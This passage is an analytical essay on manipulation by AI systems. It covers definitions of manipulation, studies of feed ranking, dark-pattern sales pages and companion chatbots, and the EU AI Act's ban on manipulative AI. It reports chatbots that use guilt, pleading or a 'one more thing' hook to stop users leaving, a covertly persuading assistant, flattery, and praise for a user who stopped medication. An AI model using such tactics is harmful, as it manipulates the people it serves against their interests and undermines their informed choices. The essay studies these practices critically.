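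One proposed remedy is to score the system on clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Changing those opinions then doesn't affect the score, so the diagram no longer has a path through them. *Agent Incentives* concludes that such a system would still deliver content people want but would have no incentive to influence their opinions. *Discovering Agents* disputes this kind of conclusion, because on one plausible interpretation of the set-up, the system would adapt its recommendations if people began to respond to them differently, and so would still be influencing them in a goal-directed way. This could happen, for example, if the company kept retraining the prediction model on users whose opinions the feed had already changed, in which case a diagram that left out the retraining would be misleading.

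Even a correct diagram of a system's incentives cannot establish that the system manipulates anyone. The system may not have learned to act on them. A half-trained feed, for example, may not yet have learned that worried users stay longer. Some incentives to change people are also welcome. Carroll and colleagues mention a system that chooses the order of mathematics exercises, and this system would be useless without its incentive to change what students believe.

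Carroll and colleagues argue that manipulation does not require an incentive either. They imagine a system with randomly set parameters that happens to change people's beliefs systematically and covertly, and appears to reason about how to do it. Nobody trained the system, so it has no incentive to do anything. A similar but more realistic case is a language model trained only to imitate human writing. It may reproduce a guilt trip because its training data contained many of them. Its training rewarded accurate imitation, whether or not the guilt trips worked on anyone.

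### Four axes and an "as if" definition

Carroll and colleagues compare definitions of manipulation by AI systems along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They say a system has intent if, judging by its behaviour, we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its actions affect some objective. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of the specific ways the system is trying to change her.

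The axes are useful because a system can score high on one and low on another. The companion chatbot's plea is overt but often harms users, and a chatbot trained to prolong conversations has an incentive to plead. The exercise default is covert and harmless. The axes let us describe both cases without first deciding whether they are manipulative.

An earlier version of the paper combined three of the axes into a definition. A system was manipulative if it acted "as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human", and did so intentionally and covertly. The words "as if" were meant to include the untrained system, which has no real incentive. The definition left out harm because beneficial influence can be manipulative and because people disagree politically about which changes in belief are harmful. The published abstract omits this definition and presents only the four axes.

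Any behaviour is consistent with pursuing some incentive, since we can invent a score that gives one point for that behaviour and none for anything else. Carroll and colleagues therefore suggested counting only objectives that are much simpler to describe than the behaviour they explain. If a system covertly influences many people, in many situations, in ways that keep them watching, it is easy to describe as pursuing engagement. If it influences one person once and otherwise acts at random, any objective that fits will be about as complicated as a list of what it did. This restriction is sensible, but it leaves open how simple an objective has to be. Requiring covertness also excludes the chatbot's plea, as the awareness test does.

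### The three tests without intent

Each of the three tests has a version that can apply to a system with no intentions.

| | Needs an intention | Needs no intention |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness test | Someone means to hide the influence, or hides what she is after | People's ordinary assumptions about the influence are wrong, and they could not easily discover this |
| Reason test | Someone deliberately interferes with people's reasoning, or moves them away from what she herself considers ideal | People respond less well to reasons, judged by the facts |
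| Harm test | Someone means to gain at the target's expense | People are worse off than they would be under a stated baseline |

Some wordings leave unclear whether manipulation requires intention. Susser and colleagues require it in their full definition, but their abstract mentions only "the use of information technology to covertly influence" people's decisions. That phrase may still imply intention, because people who use technology normally have a purpose.

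If manipulation doesn't require intention, accidents can also meet all three tests. Suppose a bug makes the clock on a sales page restart whenever it reaches zero. Visitors believe in a deadline that does not exist, reason from it and regret subscribing, just as they do with the countdown that won in testing. If we want to call only the tested countdown manipulative, we can add the condition proposed by Pepp and her co-authors, that the influence is there partly because of how it affects people. The condition also helps in choosing a remedy. Fixing the bug solves the problem, but if the company removes the tested countdown and still scores its pages only on subscriptions, automated testing may well find another page that misleads visitors in a different way.

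## What studies of feeds, sales pages and chatbots show

We can stipulate that 1,470 subscribers in an invented case regret signing up, but researchers who study real products have to find out whether people are worse off, which is much harder than measuring what they do. A company's logs record the extra minutes or sign-ups that a design produces, but not whether people are glad of the minutes or have any use for the subscription. Many of the results below are in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.8 SD is a large one.

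### Feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

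Tweets selected by Twitter's algorithm expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24 SD) than the most recent tweets. They also made readers angrier and worsened their opinion of the other side. Participants said they wanted to see the algorithm's selection slightly more than the most recent tweets overall (0.06 SD), but its political tweets less (0.18 SD). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

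If people's interests are whatever they say they want, the harm test gives mixed results, because the algorithm served users slightly better overall than a chronological feed but somewhat worse on politics. Under the reason test, the anger would be objectionable only if it was out of proportion to the tweets, which Milli and colleagues did not assess. They also did not ask what users knew about the ranking, so the study has little bearing on the awareness test.

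Milli and colleagues also re-ranked about twenty tweets for each participant by what that person had asked to see. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. A feed that follows people's stated wishes might therefore do better on the harm test but worse on the reason test, because it gives them a more one-sided set of considerations. But twenty tweets is a small pool, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

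Users also seem to misjudge what the ranking favours. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected feeds from 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label the posts for 19 values, such as tradition and caring, and compared these with the values each user said they held. In the table, 1 means that the two sets of values have the same order of importance, and −1 means opposite orders.

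| Match with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the feed promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values users thought it promoted | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well (0.30), so the mismatch came from the ranking. A replication found a slight positive match for Republicans, so the result is more secure for Democrats. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to posts to argue with them, and that the algorithm responds by showing more such posts. By one estimate, X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The researchers have not yet tested this explanation with an experiment.

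This is fairly good evidence of hidden influence, if influence is hidden when people's ordinary assumptions about it are wrong. Users thought the feed leaned at least slightly towards their values, and few could have found out otherwise without a similar analysis. The finding is not evidence of harm, since people can benefit from posts that do not express their values.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in 2023. Among the 1,206 people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (SD) and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For example, 25 percent of those who switched thought the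 criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who did not. The researchers found no significant effect on party loyalty, hostility between the parties or life satisfaction.

The feed changed what people did and thought, but the experiment gives no evidence that it left them worse off. A more conservative opinion is not a harm in itself. The results do not rule out harm either, because a general question about life satisfaction could easily miss half an hour of lost sleep, and an average could hide large losses to a few users.

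Participants knew which feed they were using, but the algorithm still changed their views. They may not have known that it promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news media, so the result of the awareness test again depends on what people have to be aware of. To apply the reason test, we would need to know whether the posts gave people good reasons to change their minds.

The results also suggest that A/B tests can miss lasting harm. When people who already used the algorithm switched to the chronological feed, their views did not move back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch. Similarly, if a company stopped using late-night viewing time as a signal for half of its current users and found no difference between the two halves, the signal could still have done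 lasting damage to both.

Some researchers now measure welfare and engagement in the same experiment. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings in a field experiment with 9,386 social media users. Its main outcomes included engagement, mental health and people's experience of the platform. Four of the rankings were meant to reduce polarization, and the study reports that they did so without lowering engagement. If that holds up, companies cannot always justify divisive posts by saying they need them to keep users.

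### Sales pages

The early experimental evidence on dark patterns comes from Luguri and Strahilevitz's *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They tested large samples of American adults, weighted to match the online population by race, age, sex, region and education (Strahilevitz, 2022, slides of the same title). After about ten minutes of questions, participants were offered identity-theft protection. They believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers never charged them and explained this afterwards (University of Chicago Law School, *Dark Patterns*).

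*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which mild dark patterns roughly doubled the number of people who signed up and aggressive ones roughly quadrupled it. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing worked especially well. Aggressive designs also provoked a backlash, whereas milder ones often went unnoticed and had more effect on less educated people.

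Luguri and Strahilevitz define dark patterns as interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse or manipulate users, or make it hard for them to express their preferences. A page selected by automated testing might not meet this definition. But the study assigned participants to designs at random, so its results show how such a page affects people, regardless of why it was chosen.

The awareness test would identify the mild patterns that people overlooked but miss many of the aggressive ones, even though those produced more sign-ups. The reason test would identify both. According to the Deceptive Patterns website's summary of work by Luguri and Strahilevitz, page design influenced people's decisions more than price did when dark patterns were present. This result supports the reason test particularly well, because price is a reason for or against buying almost anything. If people give price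 less weight on one page than on another, they are responding less well to reasons, and a company can detect this by varying the price.

These experiments also come closer than the feed studies to showing harm. The extra subscribers would have turned down the plain offer, and the law school says many of them signed up by accident for a service they did not want. They would have lost money if a company had charged them, but nobody in the experiments did. We also do not know how many real customers would have noticed the charge and cancelled, or come to value the service.

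Later experiments had similar results. *Dark patterns in online shopping* tested several patterns in an imaginary shop, and every one made people more inclined to buy on impulse. A second experiment tested three ways of helping shoppers resist, and how well they worked depended on the pattern. The purchases were hypothetical, so participants had less reason to be careful than with their own money. *Designed to Deceive*, from the University of Chicago Department of Computer Science, describes ongoing work by Marshini Chetty, Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler, and argues that knowing about dark patterns is not enough to resist them. If so, a warning could stop a dark pattern from counting as manipulation under an awareness-based definition without protecting people from it.

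### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Some real companion apps, like the invented chatbot, plead with users to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six companion apps with 200 goodbyes each. A language model played the user for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a prepared farewell. Across five of the apps, 37 percent of the replies used guilt, pressure or another emotional tactic to keep the user talking. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes mental wellbeing, used none of these tactics.

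The audit cannot show why the chatbots gave these replies. The companies earn more when people stay longer, so they have a motive to design such replies, and training on engagement could have produced them without anyone choosing them. But a model can also learn to plead by imitating fictional characters. Evidence from inside the companies would be needed to tell whether the replies meet the condition proposed by Pepp and her co-authors, that an influence is there partly because of how it affects people.

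De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on users by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave either an ordinary farewell or one of five replies copied from the apps, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The last column of the table gives their ratings, on a scale with a midpoint of 50.

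| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| There is "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

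Every tactic kept people talking longer than the neutral farewell did. Promising one more thing worked best, and it did not make people more inclined to quit. Optimizing for both time spent and return visits would therefore probably favor this reply over begging, which annoys people and is less effective.

People who read the exchanges rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, so a test for hidden influence alone would miss most of them. The promise of one more thing is a possible exception, because users may assume that the chatbot already has something particular to tell them, when it will compose a message only if they ask.

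The evidence on reasoning is mixed. Participants' ratings linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, but not to guilt or enjoyment. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to one of the tactics. In three quarters, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43 percent they answered politely, as they might to a person. This looks like the weak-willed choice that Noggle associates with pressure. However, the participants had said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so many may have had no wish to leave, whereas people who say goodbye in real use usually have somewhere else to be.

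As for harm, the most effective reply took 82 seconds of the average participant's time. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, those who received it expected no more enjoyment from continuing than those who received an ordinary farewell. Spending more time without more enjoyment is a loss for anyone who had something better to do, but the experiments did not measure sleep, loneliness or spending. They also involved only a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, and somebody who has talked to the same companion every night for a year may find its begging harder to resist.

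### Noticing and objecting

Users notice some of these tactics much more often than others. Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29, many of them students of computing or related subjects. Each person read 11 short scenarios, each with two chatbot replies, one of which contained a dark pattern. The interviewer asked whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive. Participants identified the dark pattern in 310 of 374 cases (83 percent), but the same paper also gives an average of about 7.5 scenarios out of 11 (68 percent), so the overall rate is uncertain.

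About nine in ten participants noticed when a chatbot turned sexual or recommended particular products unasked. Only about half noticed excessive flattery or needlessly long answers, because these resemble ordinary politeness and thoroughness. People probably recognize these tactics less often in daily life, because they don't normally see a neutral reply next to the manipulative one or have an interviewer asking about manipulation.

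The awareness test would identify flattery more readily than unrequested product links, although the links may have more influence on what people buy. Some users also notice flattery that others miss in the same reply, so the test is easier to apply to the practice as a whole, as Susser and colleagues recommend, than to each conversation.

People can also notice a tactic without objecting to it. In 57 of the 310 cases where participants recognized the dark pattern, they still preferred the reply that used it. One participant described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". If people's interests are whatever they want at the time, these replies did them no harm.

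But approval is a poor guide in another scenario, in which the user has stopped taking medication and the chatbot praises the decision as a spiritual awakening. One participant found the praise heart-warming but felt deceived after comparing it with the other reply, which advised talking to a doctor. An objective standard of welfare would count the praise as dangerous whether or not she had seen the other reply. No participant had stopped taking medication, so the study measured how people judge such replies, not how the replies affect them.

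### Covert and open argument

The largest experiment on covert persuasion by a chatbot found little effect on political views, although the results above might suggest that hidden influence is powerful and that the main task is to expose it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose assistant and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant over the same period, and one of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their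 position.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point change was too small to distinguish from chance, although the effect on the broader measure of attitudes was statistically significant. The effects were small largely because the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered it. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who received the covert arguments, the effect was only 0.068 SD. The relevant passages were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

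The experiment does not isolate the effect of hiding an argument, because the open conversation was also longer and more focused, and participants answered the questions immediately afterwards. Someone in the covert group might have last read about basic income weeks before answering. To isolate concealment, researchers would have to give two groups the same arguments at the same time and tell only one of them what the assistant was doing. The covert influence was also not perfectly hidden, since the covert group was slightly more likely than people with an ordinary assistant to say that their assistant was biased or trying to persuade them.

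Still, the result is awkward for anyone who looks only for hidden influence. The awareness test would flag the covert assistant, because users reasonably assumed that it had no instructions to change their minds. It would not flag the open conversation, which had about ten times the effect. This is not necessarily a mistake, since a test for manipulation does not have to rank influences by their power. The open chatbot may have persuaded people with accurate and relevant arguments, which ought to be able to produce a shift of 21 points, or it may have manipulated them openly with false claims or misplaced fear. We cannot tell which from the size of the shift, so we would have to apply the reason test to the arguments themselves.

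The harm test is little help in judging either group, because changing one's mind about basic income is not a loss, and people may have ended up better informed. If the covert arguments misled voters, even a very small effect on each could decide a close election, but the harm would fall on the public as a whole, not mainly on the people who used the chatbot.

One of the smaller results is a reason to keep looking for hidden influence anyway. Velez and colleagues took the opening messages of 437 conversations, generated a covert and an open reply to each, and scored the replies with a reward model that predicts user preferences. The covert replies scored 0.41 SD higher. A chatbot tuned on users' ratings would therefore stop arguing openly before it stopped arguing covertly, unless somebody checked for covert arguments.

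The findings on political opinions also may not extend to habits and purchases. The covert assistant could influence users only when a suitable subject came up, but every visitor to a sales page sees the countdown, and a companion chatbot can try to influence users whenever they say goodbye. Hidden influence can be considerable when exposure is guaranteed, as it was in the experiment with biased writing suggestions that Bengio and colleagues summarize. A sales page can also succeed without changing beliefs lastingly, if it gets someone to press a button before they reconsider. A subscription that renews automatically will then keep costing them money after they have forgotten the false deadline.

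## The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union prohibits some manipulative AI, but only where it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The prohibition is in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), published two days later, explain how the EU's executive interprets the article. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities enforce the ban, on their own initiative or after a complaint. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

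### The conditions

The ban applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the market or uses one. An authority also has to establish five things.

| Condition | What it requires | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Awareness for subliminal techniques, mainly reason for the others |
| Material distortion | The technique has the objective or the effect of substantially distorting behaviour | Reason |
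| Impaired decision | People are appreciably less able to make an informed decision | Reason, with some awareness |
| Different decision | They decide something they would not otherwise have decided | None of the three: a comparison with a baseline |
| Significant harm | The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to | Harm |

An influence does not have to be hidden to be banned, because a deceptive or manipulative technique can meet the first condition without being subliminal. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, extends the ban to techniques that people notice but cannot resist. The ban requires both damage to people's decision-making and significant harm, so it is narrower than either the reason test or the harm test alone.

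The Act does not define "subliminal". The Commission gives traditional examples, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice, but also includes diverting people's attention and altering their sense of time. It describes subliminal techniques as ones that leave people unaware of an influence, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions, values or opinions. Taken literally, this description would include much ordinary ranking, since few people know how a feed or a search engine works. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's circumstances, and deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

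In the Commission's view, people need to understand their options, the risks and benefits, and how the AI system may be affecting their behaviour to make an informed decision. The last requirement makes awareness part of a condition that is otherwise about reasoning. Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the affected group, a standard from consumer law. If the influence is highly personalized, they may consider its effect on a specific individual instead. They need good evidence that the system can distort behaviour, but they do not have to prove that it has already done so.

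### What "purposefully" means

The ban can apply even if nobody at the company meant to manipulate people, although the word "purposefully" seems to require such intent. The Commission counts a technique as purposefully manipulative if it is designed to undermine people's free choices or "objectively" aims to. The aim may be the system's own, as when a model learns manipulative techniques because its training data contains many of them, or because manipulating the people who rate its answers earns it better ratings.

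The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided that the company has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm. This resembles Pepp and her co-authors' condition that an influence is manipulative only if it is there partly because of how it affects people. But the Commission's idea of purpose is broader than theirs. It gives a model that reproduces guilt trips from its training data as an example of purposeful manipulation, even though the model may do so only because they were in the data, whether or not they worked on anyone.

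Under the exception, whether a company has broken the law can also depend on its precautions, so two sales pages with the same accidental false deadline could be treated differently.

Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, interpret "purposefully" more strictly. They think it implies that an authority must prove a manipulative purpose beyond doubt, so the ban would miss flattery and other behaviours that chatbots learn without anyone intending it. The Commission can reply that the article covers techniques with the objective "or the effect" of distorting behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, lawmakers added the reference to effects during negotiations so that the ban would also cover unintended changes in behaviour.

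This reply is good but not conclusive. Because "purposefully" describes the technique and "effect" describes what happens to people's behaviour, a court could hold that someone has to choose a manipulative technique deliberately, even if they need not intend its effect. The Commission gives this reading some support by saying that authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are so high. The dispute may matter less for the false countdown, because the Commission treats deceptive techniques separately and includes those that deceive people even when that was not the aim.

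### When harm is significant

The Commission recognizes physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. In judging whether a harm is significant, it considers

- how severe it is,
- its context and cumulative effects,
- how many people it affects, and how intensely,
- how vulnerable those people are, and
- how long it lasts and whether it is reversible.

Bruises and temporary discomfort normally fall below the threshold. Serious damage to someone's health exceeds it, and the Commission treats systems that encourage self-harm the same way.

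Small harms to one person can add up over time. The Commission says that psychological harm may accumulate before anyone notices it, and that short-lived effects are more serious if they recur often. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) uses this principle to argue that the ban covers a chatbot that gradually manipulates a man into significant harm.

It is less clear whether small harms to many people can add up to significant harm. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but adds that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". If a feed costs each of 100 million users ten minutes of sleep a night, it probably does not cause significant harm, although the total loss is enormous. If the average loss is still ten minutes but five million of those users each lose more than three hours, it probably does. Researchers who test AI models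 need not adopt the same threshold. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* counts lesser harms, partly because minor harm to individuals may amount to large-scale harm to society.

The ban can apply before any harm has happened. An authority can ask whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what the company did to prevent it. Companies are not responsible for harm from causes outside their control, such as when a user becomes depressed because of events in his life that the company doesn't know about.

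### Advertising and lawful persuasion

Ordinary personalized advertising is generally lawful. A recital states that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not harmful manipulation in themselves, and the Commission applies this to advertisements that AI tailors to people's preferences. The Act bans such advertisements if they use a prohibited technique and meet the ban's other conditions. For example, the Commission considers it manipulative to secretly infer shoppers' emotions and offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

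The Commission distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason but is open about the system's purpose and how it works. It thinks manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the target's expense, while persuasion tends to benefit both sides. Consent can also make a difference, as when an AI system uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language, which is allowed if they know about them and freely agree to them.

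Many advertisements do not meet the Commission's high standard for persuasion, because the advertiser explains little about how it chose them. They are still outside the ban, because they cause no significant harm and the ban applies only when all its conditions are met.

### Exploiting vulnerable groups

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems from exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". An authority must also show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it does not have to identify a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, or show that people were less able to make an informed decision. The Commission's examples include a toy that rewards children for increasingly dangerous challenges, and software that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans.

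Temporary unemployment and heavy debt can count as specific economic situations. Loneliness does not, because anyone can experience it, but exploiting it may still violate Article 5(1)(a). An earlier version from the European Parliament would also have covered "known or predicted personality traits". The final text omits them, so a feed that exploits an adult's anxious temperament is banned only if it meets the stricter conditions of Article 5(1)(a).

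### The feed, the sales page and the exercise app

The table applies the five conditions to three of the invented cases, following the Commission's interpretation.

| Condition | Night-time illness posts | False countdown | Exercise default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Probably | Yes, deceptive | Arguably subliminal |
| Material distortion | Probably | Yes | Doubtful |
| Impaired decision | Probably | Yes | Doubtful |
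| Different decision | Yes, if he would otherwise have stopped sooner | Yes, for at least 1,200 subscribers | Yes, for those who exercise more |
| Significant harm | Depends on how badly his health suffers | Probably not | No |

The user can see the illness posts but does not know that lingering on them at night brings more of them. This fits the Commission's broad description of a subliminal technique, and the feed also uses his fear. Testing the feed without the late-night signal could show whether he would otherwise have gone to bed. Harm is the hardest question, because a single bad night is not significant but months of anxiety and insomnia might be. The Commission mentions both among the possible effects of addictive design. It also describes a music service that matches songs to users' moods and falls outside the ban, partly because it avoids playing them too many depressing songs,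 a limit this feed lacks.

The ban may not apply to the sales page at all. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce outputs, and software that only compares two pages and keeps the one that sells more may not qualify. If the software does qualify, the countdown meets the first four conditions fairly easily. Only about one visitor in a hundred subscribes because of the countdown, but the average-person standard is not statistical, so an authority need not show that the countdown would sway a minimum percentage of visitors.

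The countdown probably does not cause enough harm to be banned. If each regretful subscriber loses $20, no individual has suffered a significant loss, whatever the total. The result would be different if the subscription cost thousands of dollars, or if it kept charging people until they could not pay their rent. Article 5(1)(a) does not ban every use of AI to trick website users into spending money, although Foo reported when the guidelines came out that websites would not be allowed to do this (*EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*).

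The exercise default is lawful because it does users no harm, whether or not it meets the ban's other conditions. The Commission also treats as lawful a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, since the benefit to their health outweighs their temporary discomfort. People who think that beneficial manipulation wrongs its target may still object to the chatbot, but the ban does not address that wrong. In another example, a wellbeing chatbot encourages excessive exercise without rest or water, and some users have heart attacks. The ban covers this chatbot even if the company never intended the harm. The ban could also cover the exercise app if automated testing kept raising the default until people injured themselves.

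A companion chatbot that pleads with users to stay may or may not be prohibited. The Commission would prohibit a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and leads some towards suicide, but not one that merely uses human-like features to keep them engaged. The most effective reply in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment gained 82 seconds, which is far from significant harm. To show such harm, an authority would need evidence from people who had used the app for months.

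### Hidden influence and individual weaknesses

Some of the best-known criticisms concern earlier drafts, and lawmakers have since addressed part of them. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of certain groups, and only where the harm was physical or psychological. In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Tegan Cohen (2023) objected that the proposal should have focused on hidden intention rather than hidden content. For example, a tobacco company might pay influencers to include cigarettes in their posts. Teenagers can see the cigarettes but do not know that a company put them there to get people to smoke.

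Tegan Cohen also doubts that there is a clear boundary between what people perceive consciously and what they do not. What a person consciously perceives varies with age, tiredness and attention. For example, an airline's website may preselect a paid seat and mention in small print that the customer can skip this step. She could read it, but the page draws her attention elsewhere. Machine learning could make such tricks more effective by detecting when a particular person is tired or distracted.

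The final law fits these examples better because it covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the Commission lists misdirection among the subliminal ones. But the ban applies to the examples only if an AI system is involved and significant harm is likely.

Tegan Cohen also objects that the draft assigned vulnerability to groups and assumed that everyone else could look after themselves, although AI is particularly good at finding the weaknesses of individuals. The list of groups in Article 5(1)(b) is still short. The Commission answers that Article 5(1)(a) can cover the exploitation of other weaknesses, and that authorities can consider how a system affects one specific person. A lonely adult therefore has some protection, but would have to prove more than a child would.

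### Undefined terms

Parliament's 2023 version contained most of the wording that is now law. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticized it for not defining its main terms, and proposed definitions. The Commission's description of subliminal techniques closely resembles the one they recommended, which they had taken from earlier work on AI-driven influence. They suggested identifying purposefully manipulative techniques by looking for systems that gain a reward by covertly trying to change people, although they accepted that guilt trips can be manipulative without being covert. The Commission does not require purposefully manipulative techniques to be covert.

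Franklin and colleagues proposed that an informed decision requires full comprehension, accurate and sufficient information, freedom from manipulative techniques, and an understanding of the AI's influence. Requiring freedom from manipulative techniques would have made the condition about impaired decisions redundant once the condition about techniques was met, because any decision made under such a technique would be uninformed by definition. The Commission's description leaves this requirement out, so an authority has to look at what people actually understood.

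Franklin and colleagues also wanted the ban to cover changes to people's preferences as well as their behaviour, because a system could change what someone wants now and affect what he does much later. The final text refers only to behaviour. The Commission says that distortion can involve how people form opinions and beliefs, but an authority still has to connect the change to a decision and then to significant harm. That connection would be difficult to show for a user whose feed has gradually led him to want constant warnings about illness.

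The guidelines clarify the terms but leave them imprecise. The Future of Privacy Forum considers parts of the test highly subjective and expects authorities to struggle to decide whether a technique has influenced someone's values or opinions.

### The harm threshold

The criticism that applies most directly to the final law is that its harm threshold excludes most manipulation from the ban. Li and colleagues give the examples of chatbots that flatter users or frame opinions selectively. Such replies may distort people's judgement without containing anything false, but they will rarely cause significant harm that an authority can identify. Tegan Cohen points out that voter manipulation may damage democratic institutions without physically or psychologically harming the voters themselves. The Commission now says that broader harm to society may compound harm to individuals, but this helps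 only if there is significant harm to individuals.

When the Commission proposed the Act, it argued that existing laws on data protection, consumer protection and digital services could cover other forms of manipulation. Tegan Cohen objected that many of those protections depend on notices and consent, and people cannot foresee how a company will later use their data to influence them. This is a good objection to relying on privacy notices, but it does not apply to rules that directly prohibit misleading or aggressive sales practices. Those rules also do not require significant harm.

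The harm threshold in Article 5(1)(a) leaves manipulation that is real but not very harmful outside this article's ban, so a company that complies may still have a product that manipulates people every day. The threshold is better defended as a way to reserve fines of up to 7 percent of turnover for serious cases than as a way to protect honest persuasion. Accurate advice that turns out badly would be outside the ban even without the threshold, because it involves no prohibited technique and leaves people no less able to decide.

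Another problem is proving that a system caused a particular harm. Tegan Cohen expects authorities to struggle with this because it is hard to explain how such systems work inside. The difficulty is smaller for optimizers, because a company that tested two versions of a page on randomly chosen visitors has good evidence of how the page changed their decisions. Using that evidence doesn't require understanding the software. Showing that those decisions did significant harm is harder, because companies seldom measure that harm.

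### The Code of Practice and enforcement

The EU also has a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for models with many uses, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most advanced models who sign it agree to assess and reduce large-scale, or systemic, risks, including harmful manipulation. On manipulation, the Code focuses mainly on models that could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* observes that the Code, like Article 5, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. But the Code covers what a model might make possible, so developers have to consider the risk before anyone has built a harmful product. Li and colleagues criticize the Act for applying its systemic-risk duties only to the largest models, since smaller ones can be just as misleading.

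The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act more widely on 2 August 2026, after the ban had begun, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Since then, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These powers are separate from the higher fines for manipulation under Article 5.

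Lawmakers have also added a prohibition to Article 5, which took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new wording, which covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is the same as for manipulation. An authority can establish a violation from what the system produces and, for images of adults, from whether the person agreed. Unlike with manipulation, it does not have to show that anyone made a worse decision or suffered significant harm.

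## Manipulation in consumer and platform law

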